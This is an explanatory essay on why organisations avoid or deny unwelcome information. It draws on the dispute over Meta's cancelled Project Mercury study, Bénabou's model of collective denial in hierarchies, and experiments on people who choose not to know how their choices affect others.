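A dispute over research at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shows how hard it is to tell a bad study from an unwelcome one. In 2020 Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happened when people stopped using Facebook. It became widely known in November 2025 through court filings by lawyers for American school districts that were suing Meta and other social media companies. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). News reports differ on whether the study also covered Instagram.

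The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work and said internally that media coverage of the company had tainted the results. They say that staff privately assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the findings were valid. One employee allegedly compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes, according to Dawn's *Meta buried evidence of social media harm* (2025). In their filing, the districts also accuse Meta of telling Congress that it could not measure whether its products harmed teenage girls.

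Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the result came from a pilot within a larger piece of research, and that the pilot had found only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm*. He accused the plaintiffs of quoting selectively.

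Stone is right that this kind of experiment has a weakness. People know whether they have given up Facebook, so those who expect to feel better may report that they do. But researchers can often reduce this problem, for example by asking participants beforehand what they expect and comparing people with different expectations. A flawed pilot is usually a reason to design a better study, unless the researchers think no affordable design would work.

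If the allegation is true, Meta hid information by keeping the pilot's result from the public, and declined to look further by cancelling the rest of the research. The best evidence about the cancellation would be how Meta treated other pilots. The same weakness would also have undermined a favourable result, so continuing studies with similar flaws when it liked the findings would count heavily against Meta, while routinely stopping them would support it.

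Courts have not established why Meta stopped Project Mercury. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a teenager's mental health and awarded $6 million, but the verdict did not settle that question (Clough, 2026, *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*). A trial brought by four states began in August, but less than ten days later Meta settled with 52 attorneys general, agreeing to pay up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

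Whatever Meta's reasons were, the case gives other companies a motive to be careful about research. The plaintiffs obtained the documents through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. If Meta had never begun the study, it would have had no result and no worried staff messages about it to hand over. A company could conclude that it is safer not to study whether its product is harmful, unless courts also hold it responsible for failing to find out.

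The settlement takes some of that choice away from Meta. An independent auditor will assess how the company introduces new safety features for young people and how well those features work, according to The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The audit addresses a narrower question than whether using Facebook makes people unhappy.

### How denial can spread down a hierarchy

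Legal liability is a poor explanation for some refusals. Stockton Rush dived in Titan himself, so a legal defence would not have protected him if its hull failed. People may also avoid bad news because it is unpleasant. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) uses a mathematical model to explain why they sometimes do so together.

In his model, members of an organisation work on a joint project and all receive the same good or bad news about it. Each can accept bad news and stop working, or find a way to dismiss it and carry on. They care about the result, but they also feel hope or dread while they wait. Nobody has private information, so members don't copy each other in the belief that a colleague knows more.

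Suppose, for example, that a project has a 90% chance of being sound. If everyone works on it, a sound project adds 10 to each member's payoff and a bad one subtracts 10, with half of the effect coming from the member's own work and half from colleagues' work. Working itself subtracts 1, and hope or dread counts for half as much as the result the member expects. If bad news arrives, a member's total payoff is as follows.

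| | Member accepts the news | Member denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues accept it | 0 | −1 |
| Colleagues deny it | −7.5 | −7 |

When colleagues accept the news, the project stops, and a member who also stops loses nothing. When they carry on, their work lowers his payoff by 5 whatever he does. If he faces the facts, dreading that loss lowers it by another 2.5, for a total loss of 7.5. If he joins them in denial, he loses 10, including the 5 from their work, and another 1 through his own pointless effort, but hoping for a good result is worth 4 to him in the meantime. His net loss is then 7, so he is slightly better off in denial.

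The same people could therefore all face the facts or all ignore them, although each would be better off by 7 if everyone faced them. Bénabou calls this mechanism "Mutually Assured Delusion". It operates when other people's denial does harm. If their optimism is useful even after bad news, as it often is in a sports team, a member has less to dread and finds it easier to be realistic.

In a hierarchy, a manager who persists with a bad investment can put workers out of work, while a worker who tries too hard on a doomed project does the manager little damage. Bénabou shows that, if this difference in harm is large enough, under some conditions the manager's response to bad news depends only on the manager's own temperament, and workers accept or deny the news as the manager does.

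Bénabou also considered a version in which people, instead of denying bad news, choose whether to receive it at all, which is closer to declining to look. They remember everything accurately and can learn the truth for free, but they would rather wait for the outcome than find out early. Ignorance can spread here too: if colleagues' ignorance exposes someone to a larger possible loss, finding out becomes more frightening, and that person may also prefer to wait.

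Some evidence from the 2008 financial crisis suggests that people in a risky business can believe their own optimism. Bénabou cites research which found that middle managers who worked on turning mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the market than were property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. If the managers had privately expected a crash and wanted only their bonuses, they would have had little reason to buy.

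Bénabou's model fits the accidents less well. At NASA and TEPCO, engineers were more willing than their superiors to accept that there might be a danger. They also had information that their superiors lacked, whereas everyone in the model sees the same news. At OceanGate, several people who disagreed with Rush resigned or lost their jobs. Departures like these can leave a company full of optimists even if nobody has changed their mind.

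The model helps explain why an organisation should protect dissenters before it needs them. Once people have committed to a failing project, they may all prefer not to listen to dissenters. But Bénabou argues that they would have been better off agreeing in advance to protect whistleblowers or appoint a devil's advocate, because people put less effort into denying news that is likely to come out anyway.

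### People who choose not to know

Laboratory experiments show that people avoid information even without a boss or the threat of a lawsuit. In two studies that Bénabou describes, some participants paid to avoid learning their exact rank on intelligence or physical attractiveness. They did not do this when the experimenters assigned the ranks at random, which suggests that they were protecting their opinion of themselves.

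Declining to look at a hazard usually affects other people. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) tested that kind of ignorance in an experiment. One participant chose between two options for himself and an anonymous partner. Option A paid him $6 and option B paid him $5. In the basic version, he could see that his partner would get $1 under A and $5 under B. Of the 19 people who made this choice, 74% gave up a dollar and chose B.

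Another 32 people could see only their own payments. Their partner's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both players. Participants could click a button to find out for free, but 44% did not. In the games where A harmed the partner, only 38% chose B. Apparently, many people were willing to be fair when they knew the consequences, but also chose not to find out when they could avoid it.

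These groups were small, and later research suggests that the effect is usually weaker. *Ignorance by choice*, by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), combined many such experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. In these experiments, 40% of participants avoided information about how their choices affected others. When participants could avoid the information, altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when they received it automatically. The difference in the 2007 experiment was 36 points.

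This average also suggests that information would not have changed most people's behaviour. If those who looked acted as they would have anyway, the whole drop came from the 40% who did not look. About 39% of that group would then have switched to the generous option if they had known, and the rest would have been selfish regardless or had already chosen generously.

Vu has also suggested, as an idea for further research, that strong moral language may encourage ignorance because it threatens people's view of themselves. If so, campaigns that accuse managers of not caring about safety could make them less willing to ask questions.

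The experiments are good evidence that ordinary people can use ignorance as an excuse, since the information was free and took seconds to obtain. A manager who refuses a cheap test need not be unusually callous. But the experiments cannot show how often people in organisations do this. The participants dealt with strangers over small sums and usually decided alone. A manager may know the people at risk, have a professional duty to protect them, and expect an inquiry if they die, all of which could make the manager more willing to investigate.

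Other features of organisations could make ignorance more common. A manager can leave a question to another department or say that nobody made a formal request, as happened at NASA. A manager who delays a project may also lose a promotion. Participants in the 2007 experiment knew they had a 50% chance of harming their partner, but managers often believe that the chance of harm is far below 1%. When managers refuse a test, it is therefore much harder to tell whether they are avoiding the answer or sincerely think they already know it.
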